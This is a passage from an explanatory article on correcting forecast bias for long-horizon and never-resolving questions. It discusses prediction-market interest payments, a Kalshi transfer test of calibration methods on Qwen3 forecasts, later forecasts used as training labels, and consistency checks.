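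The bias may also have changed since these markets resolved. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, partly to make prices in long-term markets more accurate. Maresca points out that markets lasting more than a year and a half have not had time to open and resolve under the new rules. The study instead simulated markets with language models as traders, where the true probability was known and the traders had the same information whether the market lasted four days or two years. The longer horizon added a bias of only 0.72 percentage points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%.

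Markets made up of language models tend to be more rational than human ones, so the simulation may understate the bias. But it shows how an old correction could do harm. Suppose long-dated prices of 80% used to be 8 points too low, and interest has since removed 83% of that error. The right forecast is now about 81%, but the old correction would still give 88%. A correction learned from long-dated markets may also be wrong on Metaculus, where the explanation based on tied-up money doesn't apply because forecasters don't stake money.

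### A transfer test on Kalshi

Dai and colleagues tested whether corrections learned on Metaculus and Polymarket also work on Kalshi. They used 3,208 Kalshi questions that resolved after August 2025, again excluding sports, cryptocurrency and weather. More than half were about financial markets, while more than half of the original questions were about politics and government. The table gives Brier scores for two language models' forecasts before and after correction by the calibrator trained on both outcomes and crowd forecasts.

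| Correction | Qwen3 32B, original platforms | Qwen3 32B, Kalshi | Qwen3 8B, original platforms | Qwen3 8B, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.238 | 0.185 | 0.258 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.251 | 0.151 | 0.258 |
| Isotonic recalibration | 0.137 | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.258 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.133 | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.235 |

Both older methods substantially improved the larger model's forecasts on the original platforms but made them worse on Kalshi. The smaller model's Brier score there was unchanged, but both methods raised its calibration error from 0.116 to about 0.15.

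The share of Yes answers may explain this. On the original test questions, 83% of answers were No, so a curve that lowered most forecasts did well. No was probably less common on Kalshi, because the highest accuracy there was 61%, and always predicting No would have been 83% accurate if the share had been the same. The calibrator reads the question, so it can correct each topic differently, which may be why it transferred better.

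The gains from training on outcomes didn't always transfer either. The Future-as-Label model beat Qwen3 32B on the original platforms but did worse on Kalshi, scoring 0.258 against Qwen's 0.238 (lower is better). OpenForecaster-8B did improve on the smaller model it was fine-tuned from, scoring 0.244 against 0.258.

This is good evidence that a correction can fail on a new platform with different topics. It is weaker evidence about late or unresolved questions, because every Kalshi question had resolved within months. The corrections were also applied to language models' forecasts, and a crowd's errors may transfer differently. The comparison doesn't include a calibrator trained on outcomes alone, so we can't tell whether the crowd labels helped the correction transfer.

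When a source has no resolved questions, the mixing method of Tiwari and colleagues uses weights fitted on all the other sources. That is a reasonable default, but the Kalshi test shows that a correction fitted elsewhere can be worse than none. A developer could run a similar test for horizon by fitting the correction on questions that lasted less than three months and testing it on those that lasted more than a year.

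### Can later forecasts replace missing outcomes?

A newer crowd forecast can serve as a label for a question that is still open, but, as in the Starship example, it keeps any errors the crowd makes about events that haven't happened yet. For a question about 2035, most of the uncertainty may remain after a year. If traders' reluctance to tie up money pushes prices towards 50%, this year's price and next year's will be biased almost equally, so a model trained on next year's price will learn the same bias.

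Comparing the crowd's earlier and later forecasts can expose errors that the crowd itself corrects, and it takes fewer questions than comparing forecasts with outcomes. If events that the crowd first puts at 70% average 75% in its forecasts a year later, the first forecasts were probably too low. When a year's changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, an average change of 5 points equals two standard errors with 36 independent questions, compared with about 340 if the developer waits for outcomes. But the crowd may make the same mistake at both dates, so a lack of change on average doesn't show that its forecasts are right.

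Lee and colleagues suggest that a later forecast can stand in for the outcome when it is close to 0% or 100%, differs clearly from the earlier forecast and comes from a well-calibrated source. Selecting labels this way can introduce a new bias. Suppose 60% is the right forecast today for every question in a group, and over the next year the forecasts rise to 96% for half of the questions and fall to 24% for the rest. The later forecasts still average 60%, but a developer who keeps only those near 0% or 100% keeps only the 96% labels. It is safer to choose a later date in advance and use every forecast from that date.

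When a question has no crowd forecast, Lee and colleagues propose using the model's own later forecast as the label, which can draw on information that was not available on the original date. They warn that this label will be noisy if the model forecasts poorly, and that a model may get the facts wrong even after the event. The method could also reward a model for not updating its forecasts, since a model that answers 50% on both dates matches its label perfectly. The developer therefore still needs resolved questions to check that the later forecasts are more accurate.

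### What can be checked if a question never resolves?

We can eventually check a correction on questions that resolve late, but not on those that never resolve. Whether a question resolves can also depend on its answer. For example, if a question asks whether a country has secretly tested a nuclear weapon, strong evidence of a test would resolve it as Yes, but a lack of evidence might leave it unresolved. Yes answers would then be more common among resolved questions than among all such questions, and reweighting by topic or horizon would not fix this.

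A developer can still check whether related forecasts are consistent. The probability of a war before 2035 can't be lower than the probability of the same war before 2030, and the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Lee and colleagues describe a test set with ten rules of this kind and report that language models often break them. These checks can expose errors but can't show that forecasts are accurate, because 10% for 2030 and 20% for 2035 are as consistent as 30% and 40%.

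Shorter versions of a long-term question provide some real outcomes. If the risk of a war is 2% a year and stays constant, the risk over eight years is about 15%. A developer could test the yearly figure on many pairs of countries, but it would take almost 800 independent cases for a 1-point error to equal two standard errors. Even then, the developer wouldn't know whether the risk will rise later, which may be the main reason for asking about 2035.

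A developer can replace a vague question, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education, with the question of what a named panel of teachers will conclude about it on a set date. That question will resolve, so a model can learn to predict the panel's verdict. But a forecasting score can't measure whether the panel is right.
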